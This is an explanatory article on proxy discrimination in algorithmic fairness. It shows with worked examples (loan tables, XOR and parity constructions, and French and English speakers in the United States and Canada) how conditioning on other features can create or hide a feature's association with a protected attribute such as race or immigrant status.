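# Proxies that depend on other features: how conditioning creates or hides a link to a protected attribute

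## What a proxy is and how association is measured

In research on algorithmic fairness, a proxy is information that can stand in for a personal attribute on which a decision should not depend, such as race, sex or immigrant status. The usual example is the postcode. In a city where ethnic groups live in different districts, anyone who knows an applicant's postcode can guess their ethnicity better than chance. Proxies matter because deleting the attribute from the data, the simplest safeguard against discrimination, leaves them in place.

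Proxies are also harder to identify than the postcode example suggests, because how much one feature reveals about an attribute can depend on which other features an observer already knows. In the extreme case, known as exclusive or (XOR), a feature is useless for guessing the attribute by itself but reveals it completely when combined with a second feature.

### Why deleting the attribute does not settle the matter

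A lender might remove race from its records before training a model to predict which applicants will default, but keep postcode, income and repayment history. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes how this can still lead to discrimination. If past borrowers in one postcode often defaulted, the model can predict that new applicants from there will default too, and the lender rejects them. If postcode correlates with racial origin, the lender has then harmed people of a certain origin while holding no data on race. Computer scientists use the term "redundant encodings" when other columns of the data also encode the deleted attribute.

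*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) measured how well the other features in a set of real mortgage applications from the Boston area predict a protected attribute. Gillis removed the attribute, trained a model to guess it from everything that remained, and scored the guesses by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.84 for whether the applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status, mostly from traditional lending variables.

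When Gillis trained a model to predict loan default without using race or the ten variables most correlated with it, the gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers narrowed but persisted. The size of the gap means little because the default rates were simulated. Gillis's explanation matters more, which is that measuring each variable's correlation with race separately misses how the variables work together.

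A model may or may not use an attribute that it could recover from its inputs. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, showed that a standard model does. Tenev took real mortgage decisions, added an artificial bias against one ethnic group, and trained a common machine-learning method on the result. The model reproduced the bias even though ethnicity was not among its inputs. Because Tenev had added the bias, its source was known.

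Deletion has the same weakness in written documents. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from police reports with race, names and skin colour blacked out. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested how well a statistical model could predict, within a single county, which arrested people were non-White. Across 1,445 reports, the AUC was 0.82 with all the information and 0.70 without the categories that the state tells prosecutors to redact. It fell to 0.63 when the researchers also removed locations and details such as hairstyle. They used a language model to rate the clues in each report, and experienced prosecutors may be better or worse at reading them.

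A lender that deleted every feature correlated with race would have little information left for deciding whom to lend to. Income, credit score and debt all correlate with race, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) points out, and lenders routinely use them to judge whether a borrower can repay. Identifying the troubling features therefore requires a more exact definition of a proxy than correlation with race.

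### Capacity and use

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveyed existing definitions and broke them into parts. The survey starts from two similar-sounding sentences, "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first describes where people live and would be true even if the lender had no model, while the second describes the model.

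Let T be the protected attribute, which Tschantz calls the "target" of the proxy. Let Y be the outcome the model is meant to predict, such as default, and Ŷ its prediction. Let P be the candidate feature, the input that may be a proxy, and X′ all the model's other inputs.

Capacity is how accurately someone could recreate T from P. Proxy use is the influence of P on Ŷ. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), who apply the scheme to European law in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, illustrate the difference with face recognition. A modern algorithm could probably detect skin colour in a photograph, so the photographs have capacity for race, but a system trained on them does not necessarily use that capacity to anyone's disadvantage.

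There is more than one way to test whether a model uses P. Tschantz generalises a test from Datta and colleagues, which changes P while holding every other input fixed and checks whether the prediction changes for at least one setting of those inputs. Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to let the other inputs respond to the change in P. Suppose a model adds P to a second input, and in the real population a rise in P always lowers that input by the same amount. The model uses P under the Datta test, because changing P alone changes the prediction, but not under the Kilbertus test, because the change in the second input cancels the change in P.

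In Tschantz's account, five further elements strengthen the case for calling something proxy discrimination but are not necessary: the model does not use T itself; its predictions become associated with T; the use of P causes that association; the model uses P because of P's capacity; and the model uses P because it lacks T. Capacity and use alone can seem insufficient, as a medical example shows. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant has some capacity for race, and a model predicting sickle-cell anaemia would certainly use it, but it would be odd to say that the model used the test as a stand-in for race.

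Tschantz treats capacity as a matter of degree, with no threshold at which a feature becomes a proxy. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, adopts a definition from Weerts and colleagues that is also graded, based on the "extent" to which the feature recreates the attribute. The degree also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with T worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. An auditor therefore has to choose the relevant population before measuring the association.

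### Independence, conditioning and mutual information

The numbers come from elementary probability. Suppose 400 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for loans, and the lender knows whether each person applied in the first or second half of the year.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied January to June | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Applied July to December | 280 | 280 | 560 |

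Date and group are independent here. Two variables are independent when the share of people in every cell equals the share in its row times the share in its column. The first row holds 30% of applicants and the first column 50%, which multiply to 15%, and 120 is indeed 15% of 800. The date is no help in guessing the group. Postcode is different:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 300 | 100 | 400 |
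| West | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Conditioning means restricting attention to the people who have a given value of a variable. Among all applicants, the probability of belonging to group A is 0.5. Conditional on an eastern postcode, it is Pr(T = A | P = East) = 300/400 = 0.75, and conditional on a western one, it is 0.25.

Mutual information, written I(P;T), turns this shift into a single figure. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about T that comes from learning P. For an attribute with two values, one of which has probability q, the uncertainty in bits is

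H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This equals 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. Before the lender looks at postcodes, its uncertainty about an applicant's group is H(0.5) = 1 bit. Afterwards it is H(0.75) = 0.811 bits in the east and, by symmetry, in the west. So I(P;T) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. For the application dates the same calculation gives zero. In general, mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, but an ordinary correlation coefficient can be zero for variables that are linked in a curved or irregular way.

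Mutual information is an average, however, so it can be low even when a feature reveals group membership for a few people. Sharma gives the example of a feature that is 0 for all non-members of a group and 1 for some of its members. If the feature were 1 for only 8 of the 400 people in group A and 0 for everyone else, the mutual information would be only about 0.01 bits, but a model could still identify those eight people as members of group A with certainty.

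Conditional mutual information, I(P;T|X′), is the average amount by which learning P reduces uncertainty about T when the lender already knows X′. Suppose X′ is a single input, whether the applicant rents or owns a home. The postcode table then splits into one table for renters and one for owners.

| Renters | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 198 | 22 | 220 |
| West | 78 | 102 | 180 |

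| Owners | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 102 | 78 | 180 |
| West | 22 | 198 | 220 |

The calculation is the same as before, but done separately for each table. Of the 400 renters, 276 belong to group A, a share of 0.69, which leaves 0.893 bits of uncertainty. The share is 0.90 among renters in the east and 0.43 among those in the west, so knowing a renter's postcode lowers the average uncertainty to 0.702 bits, a reduction of 0.191 bits. The owners' table is a mirror image and gives the same reduction, so the average over both tables, I(P;T|X′), is also 0.191 bits. By coincidence, this nearly equals the reduction from postcode when the lender knew nothing else.

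### Conditioning and intervening

All these figures describe people as they are, so they measure a feature's capacity to act as a proxy. Measuring whether a model uses the feature requires intervening, which means setting the feature's value and seeing what the model does. Tschantz writes Pr(Ŷ | P = p) for observing a value and Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p)) for setting it.

Suppose the lender approves every owner and refuses every renter. Conditioning on postcode shows that 180 of the 400 eastern applicants get a loan (45%), compared with 220 of the 400 western ones (55%). If an auditor changes the postcode on every application to "East" and runs the rule again, it approves 400 of the 800 applicants (50%). Changing every postcode to "West" gives the same result. The rule does not use postcode, and the ten-point difference arose because owners are more common in the west.

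Conditioning on an eastern postcode also brings in the other features typical of eastern applicants, whereas intervening on postcode changes it and leaves those features as they were. The two operations give the same result when all the model's inputs are fixed, because postcode then gives no further information about the other inputs. The rule approves 31% of group A and 69% of group B, and this gap comes entirely from home ownership, so showing that the rule does not use postcode does not clear the lender.

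### Three quantities and the rule that connects them

An auditor who asks how much P reveals about T can therefore mean any of three quantities, and the loan example gives a value for each.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| I(P;T) | Marginal association: what P reveals about T when nothing else is known | 0.189 bits |
| I(P;T\|X′) | Conditional association: what P adds once the other inputs are known | 0.191 bits |
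| I(P,X′;T) | Joint capacity: what P and the other inputs reveal about T together | 0.298 bits |

With dozens of inputs, nobody can fill in the tables by hand, so researchers estimate joint capacity indirectly. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other columns and report its AUC, much as Gillis did. The result depends partly on the classifier, so a low score from a weak one is poor evidence that the capacity is missing. Tschantz gives the example of an attribute that equals the product of two inputs. The pair determines the attribute exactly, but a method restricted to weighted sums would struggle to find the relationship.

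The chain rule of information theory ties the quantities together:

I(P,X′;T) = I(X′;T) + I(P;T|X′).

The total information the inputs give about an applicant's group equals the information from the other inputs alone plus whatever P adds to them. Home ownership alone gives 1 − 0.893 = 0.107 bits, and postcode adds 0.191, for a total of 0.298. If the lender starts with postcode instead, it gives 0.189 bits and home ownership adds 0.109. The total is the same in either order, but the share credited to each feature generally changes.

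Since none of these terms can be negative, joint capacity is never smaller than the marginal or the conditional association of P. The marginal association I(P;T) can be larger or smaller than the conditional association I(P;T|X′), and either can be zero while the other is substantial. An auditor who computes only one of them may therefore pass a feature they would have flagged using the other.

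## The XOR example: a feature informative only together with another

Exclusive or (xor) produces the widest possible gap between marginal and conditional association. Tschantz builds the example from two independent bits, the protected attribute T and another bit X₁, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The four combinations of T and X₁ are therefore equally common among people. The candidate feature is P := T xor X₁, where := means that the right-hand side determines the left. P equals 1 when T and X₁ differ and 0 when they agree.

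| T | X₁ | P = T xor X₁ | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

The people with P = 1 are in the two middle rows. Half of them have T = 0 and half have T = 1, and the same is true of the people with P = 0. Learning P leaves the odds of T = 1 even, so I(P;T) = 0. X₁ is independent of T by construction, so I(X₁;T) = 0 as well.

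Each combination of P and X₁ occurs in only one row of the table, so together they determine T by the rule T = P xor X₁. Knowing both reduces uncertainty about T from 1 bit to 0, so the joint capacity I(P,X₁;T) is 1 bit. By the chain rule, the conditional association I(P;T|X₁) is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. P's marginal association with T is therefore zero while its conditional association is at its maximum, whereas in the loan example the two were almost the same for postcode.

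This happens because the relationship between P and T depends on X₁. P equals T among people with X₁ = 0 and is the opposite of T among people with X₁ = 1. P therefore determines T exactly within each group, but the two relationships cancel out in the whole population.

Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, trace the first example of this kind to Bernstein in 1927. They also prove that whenever three variables are pairwise independent but not jointly independent, each pair becomes dependent once the third is known. The numbers therefore give no reason to call P the proxy rather than X₁.

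### When the model has to infer the second bit

In Tschantz's version, the outcome Y is T, so a model that learns to predict the outcome well learns to recover the protected attribute. (A decision that is an XOR of T and another bit is a different case.) P has the capacity to target T if and only if the model can determine X₁, either because X₁ is an input or because the model can infer it from its inputs.

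A hypothetical lender has collected P for years, and an auditor finds no association between P and T. The lender then adds X₁ to its application form, and the auditor finds no association between X₁ and T either. Both findings are correct, but the lender's model can now identify everyone's group by combining P with X₁, even though P itself has not changed.

Deleting X₁ may not stop a model from inferring T, just as deleting T does not, because the remaining inputs may still predict the deleted feature. Suppose the lender drops X₁, but a model can guess it from the remaining inputs with 90% accuracy, with errors equally common in every row of the table. By combining P with this guess, the model gets T right whenever the guess is right. The remaining uncertainty about T is H(0.9) = 0.469 bits, so P and the guess together provide 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits of information about T.

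| Accuracy of the guess at X₁ | Information about T from P and the guess |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

A guess that is right three times in four makes P as informative as postcode was in the loan example. Tschantz's "if and only if" therefore covers the two extremes, which fits the view that capacity is a matter of degree.

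### How exact the balance has to be

The marginal associations in the example are exactly zero only because X₁ is balanced. Let a be the share of people with X₁ = 1 in the group with T = 0, and b the share in the group with T = 1. Then P equals 1 for a share a of the first group and a share 1 − b of the second. P is independent of T only if a = 1 − b, and X₁ is independent of T only if a = b. Both conditions hold only when a and b are one half.

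If X₁ equals 1 only 40% of the time in both groups, P equals 1 for 40% of one group and 60% of the other. Guessing that T equals P is then right 60% of the time, and P alone gives 0.03 bits of information about T. If X₁ is a fair coin, P equals 1 for half of each group and by itself gives no information about T, regardless of the groups' relative size. This holds even if only 10% of people have T = 1.

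Karper (2018), in *Feature and Variable Selection in Classification*, imagines a tumour that is malignant if only one of two genes has mutated. If both have mutated, the mutations cancel out and no tumour grows. Karper describes each gene as useless on its own, but that is true only if the other gene has mutated in half of the patients. If the second gene had mutated in 10% of them, a patient with a mutation in the first would have a 90% chance of a malignant tumour, and a patient without one would have a 10% chance.

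Many causal inference methods assume that exact balance does not occur, so researchers in the field have studied whether it is likely in real data. They use these methods to try to recover a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Under the faithfulness assumption, two variables are independent in the data only if the graph does not connect them. XOR violates this assumption because arrows run from T to P and from X₁ to P, yet P is independent of each one separately.

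Violations have probability zero if the numbers describing the system vary continuously and independently of one another, which is the usual condition, as given in *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017). For example, if the share of people with X₁ = 1 could be any number between 0 and 1, the probability that it is exactly 0.5 is zero. But Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, note that such results rest on somewhat arbitrary mathematical choices. The condition also fails when people set the numbers on purpose. For example, a standard way to encrypt a message is to XOR it with random bits that are exactly balanced by design.

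Near balance is as troublesome for an auditor as exact balance. If X₁ equals 1 for 49% of people, P equals 1 for 49% of one group and 51% of the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need records on about 20,000 people, half from each group. Even then, the association would be only 0.0003 bits, which no reasonable threshold would flag, although P reveals T completely once X₁ is known.

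Small samples can also hide clear associations. Marx and colleagues cite work showing that apparent violations of faithfulness turn up "surprisingly often" in finite data. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the output is 1 when exactly one of three fair bits is 1, and 0 otherwise, with a 10% error rate. The output is 1 in 30% of cases when a given bit is 1 and in 50% when it is 0, so each bit alone is informative. From 100 samples, a standard search method that adds variables one at a time found only 28% of the relevant variables, while Lee and colleagues' method, which can consider four variables together, found all of them. With 1,000 samples, both methods found them all.

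A real connection can also be invisible marginally without an XOR pattern. Marx and colleagues retell an example from Hesslow in which contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects were equal, women who took the pill would have thrombosis exactly as often as women who did not, and the link would appear only after conditioning on pregnancy. There is also some evidence of three-way dependence in real data, since earlier researchers found strong interactions among three variables in currency trading. This evidence does not establish how common near-perfect XOR patterns are in lending or hiring records. An exact XOR with a protected attribute is probably rare, but partial versions, in which a feature is much more revealing in combination than alone, do not require an exact balance.

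### Parity over three or more bits

XOR extends to any number of bits as parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Let P := T xor X₁ xor X₂, where T, X₁ and X₂ are fair, independent bits. P and X₁ together give no information about T, because the unknown X₂ flips the result half the time. Recovering T requires all three features. With n features constructed this way, any n − 1 of them give no information about T, so an auditor who tested every pair of features could still miss a perfect proxy made of three.

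Lee and colleagues work through a noisy version of XOR in which a fourth bit equals the parity of three fair coins 90% of the time. No single coin or pair of coins is associated with the fourth bit, but all three together give 0.53 bits of information about it.

Adding bits makes the pattern easier to hide and harder to exploit. It is easier to hide because the XOR of two unbalanced bits is more balanced than either. If X₁ and X₂ each equal 1 for 40% of people, P agrees with T in 52% of cases rather than 60%, and P alone gives about 0.001 bits of information about T. The pattern is harder to exploit because a model that must infer the missing bits accumulates errors. If it predicts X₁ and X₂ with 90% accuracy each, and the errors are independent, it recovers T with 82% accuracy. With five such bits to predict, accuracy falls to 66%.

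Marx and colleagues say that nobody knows how often real data contain dependencies that appear only when more than three variables are considered together. On well-known benchmark datasets, Lee and colleagues found some benefit in considering four variables at a time rather than three, which suggests that the problem extends beyond pairs of features.

### What a model is able to compute

The figure of 1 bit assumes an observer who can use P and X₁ in any way at all. Many models cannot. Suppose an auditor fits a linear regression, which predicts T as a constant plus a weighted sum of P and X₁. The average of T is 0.5 whether P is 0 or 1, and 0.5 whether X₁ is 0 or 1, and the two features are independent of each other. Both coefficients are therefore zero, and the regression predicts 0.5 for everyone. Adding one more column, the product P·X₁, changes the result completely:

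T = P + X₁ − 2·P·X₁.

This formula is exact. When both features are 0 it gives 0, when only one is 1 it gives 1, and when both are 1 it gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The product adds no information beyond the two columns, but it must be supplied as a separate input because a linear regression does not multiply its inputs together.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a measure. It defines usable information as how much an input reduces the lowest prediction error an observer can achieve with a given family of models. If the family includes every possible model, the measure equals mutual information. If it includes only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, the measure is proportional to R², the share of the variance that the regression explains. For P and X₁, R² is 0 without the product column and 1 with it.

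Processing data can increase the usable information in it, even though it cannot increase the mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything in the original text, though a reader learns far more after decrypting it. Similarly, a lender that adds columns multiplying existing features together can let a simple model infer a protected attribute without collecting any new facts.

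Decision trees can represent XOR, but training may not find it. A tree divides people by one feature, then divides each part again, so splitting on P and then on X₁ separates T = 0 from T = 1 perfectly. But the usual training method is greedy, meaning that at each step it makes the single split that most improves the predictions. Splitting first on P leaves both halves evenly divided between T = 0 and T = 1, which is no improvement, and the same is true of X₁. The method will therefore choose any feature with even a slight association with T over either of them.

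Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, measured how much this matters for random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. They simulated an outcome that depended on the product of two centred features, neither of which had any effect alone, as well as on four features with simple effects and some noise. With 500 samples, an ordinary random forest had a mean squared error of 0.52. A variant that considers splits on two features at once had an error of 0.15, and another that makes some splits at random before choosing the next one greedily had an error of 0.20.

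A model that captured everything except the interaction would have had an error of about 0.69, so the ordinary forest had learned part of the interaction. But even with a million samples, it did worse than either variant did with 5,000. Blum and colleagues add that interacting features may not be completely hidden when they are correlated with other features, but that the greedy method's performance still suffers.

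These limits apply to the lender's model as well as to an auditor's test. A purely additive model cannot use P and X₁ as an XOR proxy, but the lender might later replace it with a model that can, using the same data.

A more flexible model is not always more likely to use a particular feature. Tschantz shows this by adding a third input to the earlier product example, T := X₁·X₂. This input, X₃ := X₁·X₂ + noise, is a noisy copy of the attribute, and a model limited to weighted sums may use it as an imperfect proxy. A quadratic model can multiply X₁ by X₂ to construct the exact proxy, so it does not need X₃.

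Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, so that their product is XOR in a different notation, and the noise is independent with a variance of 1. The best linear model gives X₁ and X₂ a weight of zero and X₃ a weight of 0.5, and it explains half of the variance in T. The best quadratic model explains all of the variance and gives X₃ a weight of zero. Deleting X₃ would therefore leave the linear model unable to explain any of the variance in T, but it would not change the quadratic model's predictions.

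### The same problem in feature selection

Machine-learning researchers met this difficulty when deciding which columns of a dataset to keep, long before they worried about proxies. They wanted to find informative features in order to use them, which is the opposite of an auditor's goal, but they had to avoid the same mistake of judging each feature on its own.

Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, observed that a definition of relevance based on one feature at a time fails for parity. They proposed two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone would make the best possible classifier worse. It is weakly relevant if removing it alone would do no harm, but adding it to some subset of the other features would help. Any other feature is irrelevant.

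Kohavi and John's test case was an XOR with some extra columns. The label T is the XOR of P and X₁, and the features are P, X₁, the negation of X₁, an unrelated bit, and its negation. P is strongly relevant because no other feature can replace it. X₁ and its negation are weakly relevant because either can replace the other. The last two features are irrelevant. Of the earlier definitions they examined, one makes all five features irrelevant and another makes all five relevant.

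They also showed that a relevant feature can be useless to a particular model. In one example, a label computed from three fair bits is 1 if the first two bits are both 1 or if the third is 1. All three bits are relevant. But if a model can only check whether every bit on some list has a required value, it does best by checking the third bit alone, which is right 87.5% of the time. Adding either of the other bits to the list makes the model less accurate.

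The problem had become more pressing by 2003, because genetics researchers often had between 6,000 and 60,000 variables and fewer than 100 patients. Many ranked the variables by their individual correlation with the outcome and discarded the lowest-ranked. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) uses a picture of XOR to show how this can discard useful variables. It has four clusters of points at the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite corners belonging to the same class. The classes overlap completely along either axis alone, but they are easy to tell apart in two dimensions, though not with a straight line. Guyon and Elisseeff conclude that "two variables that are useless by themselves can be useful together".

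A second figure showed a less extreme case, in which only one variable is informative on its own, but adding the other still improves the separation. Guyon and Elisseeff advised anyone who suspected that features depended on one another to add products of features, as far as computing power allowed. They still recommended ranking single variables as a baseline, since it is fast and less prone to finding patterns in noise.

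Mnich and Rudnicki (2018), in *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search*, tested what happens when an XOR pattern is mixed in with many other columns. They generated 5,000 records with 351 variables. The label depended only on the signs of three base variables, combined as a three-bit parity. The other columns included noisy copies of the base variables, 20 weighted sums of them, 20 more sums with noise added, and 300 columns unrelated to the label.

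Testing one variable at a time found none of the three base variables or their noisy copies. It flagged 10 of the 20 weighted sums, two of the noisy sums and one unrelated column. Testing pairs found all three base variables, although no two of them are informative as a pair. A pair can be informative when it includes a weighted sum, because the sum already mixes the base variables. Real datasets often contain derived columns such as totals and ratios, so a search does not always have to test as many variables together as the pattern involves.

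Mnich and Rudnicki then trained random forests on the variables each search selected. The error rate was 5.4% for the one-variable search, 1.9% for the search over pairs, and 1.7% for the search over triples. It was lowest, at 0.4%, when the forest received only the three base variables. This is compatible with the failure Blum and colleagues describe, because with no other features available, the trees had to split on the ones that mattered.

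If the label in this experiment had been a protected attribute, an auditor who tested each column separately would have flagged 13 columns for deletion. The three base variables would have stayed in the data, and a model could have recovered the attribute from them almost perfectly.

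## The language example: an association that sharpens within each country

Few real features behave like the fair coins in the XOR example. Tschantz gives a more realistic case, in which a person's country has the role of X₁. The language people speak at home becomes much more strongly associated with being an immigrant after conditioning on the country where the home is. For example, speaking French at home is a poor clue to whether someone has immigrated until one learns whether the home is in Paris or in Houston. Here immigrant status is the protected attribute T, home language is the candidate feature P, and country is the other input X′.

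### Two invented countries

Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 households, 100 of them immigrant. Most people in A speak language a, and most people in B speak language b.

| | Non-immigrant | Immigrant | Total | Immigrant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, speaks a | 880 | 30 | 910 | 3% |
| Country A, speaks b | 20 | 70 | 90 | 78% |
| Country B, speaks a | 20 | 70 | 90 | 78% |
| Country B, speaks b | 880 | 30 | 910 | 3% |
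| Both countries, speaks a | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Both countries, speaks b | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

Across both countries, 10% of each language's speakers are immigrants, so language alone gives 0 bits of information about immigrant status. Country alone also gives 0 bits, because each country has the same share of immigrants. But within country A, households that speak language b are very probably immigrant, and those that speak language a are very probably not. Without either feature, there are H(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a household is immigrant. Knowing both reduces this to 0.26 bits, so the joint capacity is 0.21 bits. By the chain rule, all of it is conditional association.

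A lender could also combine the two columns into one that records whether the household speaks a language other than its country's main one. That column alone gives 0.21 bits, so an auditor who tested columns one at a time would flag it but pass the two columns the lender calculated it from.

If the lender operates only in A, language gives 0.21 bits without a country column or any conditioning, because every record already comes from A. Language gives zero bits only when the data combines the two countries.

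### When one country is larger

Now make B four times larger and leave everything else as it was. The pooled figures change, although nothing has changed inside either country.

| Both countries | Non-immigrant | Immigrant | Immigrant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks a | 960 | 310 | 24% |
| Speaks b | 3,540 | 190 | 5% |

Language alone now gives about 0.05 bits, and the pooled association is reversed in country A. Speakers of a are nearly five times as likely as speakers of b to be immigrants in the pooled data, but much less likely in A. The joint capacity is still 0.21 bits, so country adds 0.16 bits.

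An auditor who ranked households by the pooled figures, putting speakers of a above speakers of b, would get an AUC of 0.70 over the whole dataset, which looks like moderate success at guessing who is an immigrant. But the AUC is 0.84 within country B and 0.16 within country A, where the ranking is far worse than chance.

Pooled figures mostly describe whichever country supplied most of the records, so making B even larger improves the pooled figure as a description of B but not of A. With nine households in B for every one in A, language alone gives 0.10 bits, and the association still points in the wrong direction for A.

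### Simpson's paradox and the resemblance to XOR

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) opens by defining the paradox as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into parts. The language example fits this definition but not the standard version of the paradox, in which the association has the same direction in every part but reverses or disappears in the whole population.

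Simpson's figures from 1951 illustrate the standard version. Of 52 patients, 40 received a treatment and 12 did not, and half of each group recovered. But treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones among both men (8 of 13, against 4 of 7) and women (12 of 27, against 2 of 5). The benefit disappears in the combined figures because women recovered less often than men and made up most of the treated group but less than half of the untreated group.

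For this to happen, the variable that divides the population has to be related to both of the others, as sex was to treatment and recovery. In the invented example, country is unrelated to immigrant status. The pooled association vanishes instead because speaking language a makes immigrant status less likely in A and more likely in B, and the two effects cancel.

The difference matters for how an auditor controls for country. Tschantz suggests measuring the association between P and T with one statistical model across all subpopulations, such as a multiple linear regression, because testing each one separately would turn up some associations by chance. The auditor must then choose the model. With the two equal countries, a regression that includes language and country as separate terms gives both a coefficient of zero, so the auditor would miss the association despite controlling for country.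 To detect it, the regression also needs the product of the two columns, as with XOR.

Associations that run in opposite directions in two subpopulations may also be more common than standard reversals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which standard reversals occurred in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables. In tables generated that way, the two subpopulations would have associations in opposite directions half the time. Real populations are not random tables, however, and according to the entry, it is unclear how much such simulations reveal about real data, where researchers can divide people in many ways.

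The example is close to a noisy XOR. In an exact XOR, every immigrant household would speak the other country's language and no other household would. Here that rule is right for 950 households in every 1,000, only 50 more than guessing that nobody is an immigrant. It misclassifies 2% of non-immigrants but 30% of immigrants. Language and country together remove 45% of the uncertainty about immigrant status, whereas P and X₁ removed all the uncertainty about T.

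Another difference is that P and X₁ were independent in Tschantz's XOR, while 91% of households in each invented country speak its main language. A lender that deleted the country column would probably not remove the second half of the proxy, because currencies, telephone numbers and address formats also reveal the country.

### French and English in the United States and Canada

Real figures for Canada and the United States could replace the invented ones, since the countries share English and French and both publish figures on immigrants who speak them. The United States and Mexico would also suit the example, because the main language of each is a minority language in the other, but the 2020 census language results from INEGI, Mexico's statistics agency, count speakers of indigenous languages, not of English or Spanish.

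The American figures come from *Language Use in the United States* (Dietrich and Hernandez, 2022), a Census Bureau report on a 2019 survey. The report does not give the number of foreign-born people who speak only English at home, but subtracting the foreign-born speakers of every other language from the foreign-born total leaves about 7.3 million. The Canadian figures are 2016 census counts from *Immigration and language in Canada, 2011 and 2016* (Chavez, 2019) and exclude people without permanent residence.

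| | Speakers (millions) | Immigrants (millions) | Immigrant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, French | 1.2 | 0.6 | 49% |
| United States, English only | 241.0 | 7.3 | 3% |
| Canada, French | 7.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Canada, English | 25.6 | 6.2 | 24% |
| Both countries, French | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16% |
| Both countries, English | 266.6 | 13.5 | 5% |

In the United States, French speakers are about 16 times as likely as English-only speakers to be immigrants, but in Canada they are less than half as likely as English speakers to be immigrants. In the pooled figures they are three times as likely, which is the opposite of the pattern in Canada, where 87% of these French speakers live.

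Part of the pooled gap would remain if the data excluded French speakers in the United States. Immigrants would then make up 10% of French speakers and 5% of English speakers. The gap would remain because all the French speakers left in the data live in Canada, where immigrants are common in both language groups, while most English speakers live in the United States, where few people who speak only English are immigrants. The real figures therefore combine the opposite directions of the invented example with the uneven mixing in Simpson's example.

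Measured in bits, the effect is small. Language gives 0.003 bits about immigrant status in the pooled data and an average of 0.008 bits once the country is fixed. Country alone gives more, 0.03 bits, because immigrants are a much larger share of these speakers in Canada. The figure for language is low partly because only one in 200 of the Americans in the table speaks French. An average over everyone is a poor guide to what a model could infer about that small group, as it was for the feature that identified eight people out of 400.

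A broader feature is more informative. In the United States in 2019, 55% of people who spoke a language other than English at home were foreign-born, compared with 3% of those who spoke only English. This feature gives 0.22 bits, almost the same as language did within each invented country. The share of people who speak another language at home has changed little since then. USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* puts it at 22.9% of people aged five and over in 2025, up from 22%.

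Some languages, such as Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, are a strong sign of immigration in both the United States and Canada. In the United States, 87% of Tagalog speakers were born abroad. Statistics Canada's *Non-official language speakers* (2025) puts the Canadian share at more than nine in ten. An auditor would therefore find the association with or without conditioning on country. Conditioning matters most for a language that is common in one country and uncommon in the other.

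Canada's national figures for French also mix Quebec with the rest of the country, so they partly reflect who lives in Quebec. French was the first official language of 54% of immigrants in Quebec in 2021 but of only 1.4% of those elsewhere in Canada, according to Statistics Canada's *New historical data tables on immigration and official languages* (2024). An auditor working for a Montreal bank would therefore need figures for the province or the city.

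### What the official categories leave out

The two countries measure language differently. The American survey asks whether a person speaks a language other than English at home, so someone who speaks both French and English there counts as a French speaker. As Dietrich and Hernandez point out, many people in the "English only" group may speak other languages elsewhere. Canada's figures record a person's first official language, which Statistics Canada works out from answers about mother tongue, home language and knowledge of English and French. An immigrant who speaks Tagalog at home and English at work may therefore count as English-speaking in Canada, but not in the United States.

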